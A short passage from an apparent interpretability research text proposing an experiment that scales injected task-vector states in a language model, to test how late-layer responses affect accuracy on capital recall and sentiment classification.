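The steering results may even reverse for task vectors. Aparin and Gaintseva aimed to make every text more positive or more truthful, and weakening the later layers' response did little harm to that goal. An early task vector for capitals depends on that response, so increasing the state's norm after the injection should reduce accuracy. On sentiment classification, where a late vector may only need to promote two labels, increasing the norm might have little effect. Multiplying the injected state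 by factors such as 0.8 and 1.2, on both tasks and at several layers, would test this directly because it doesn't change the state's direction at the injection layer.
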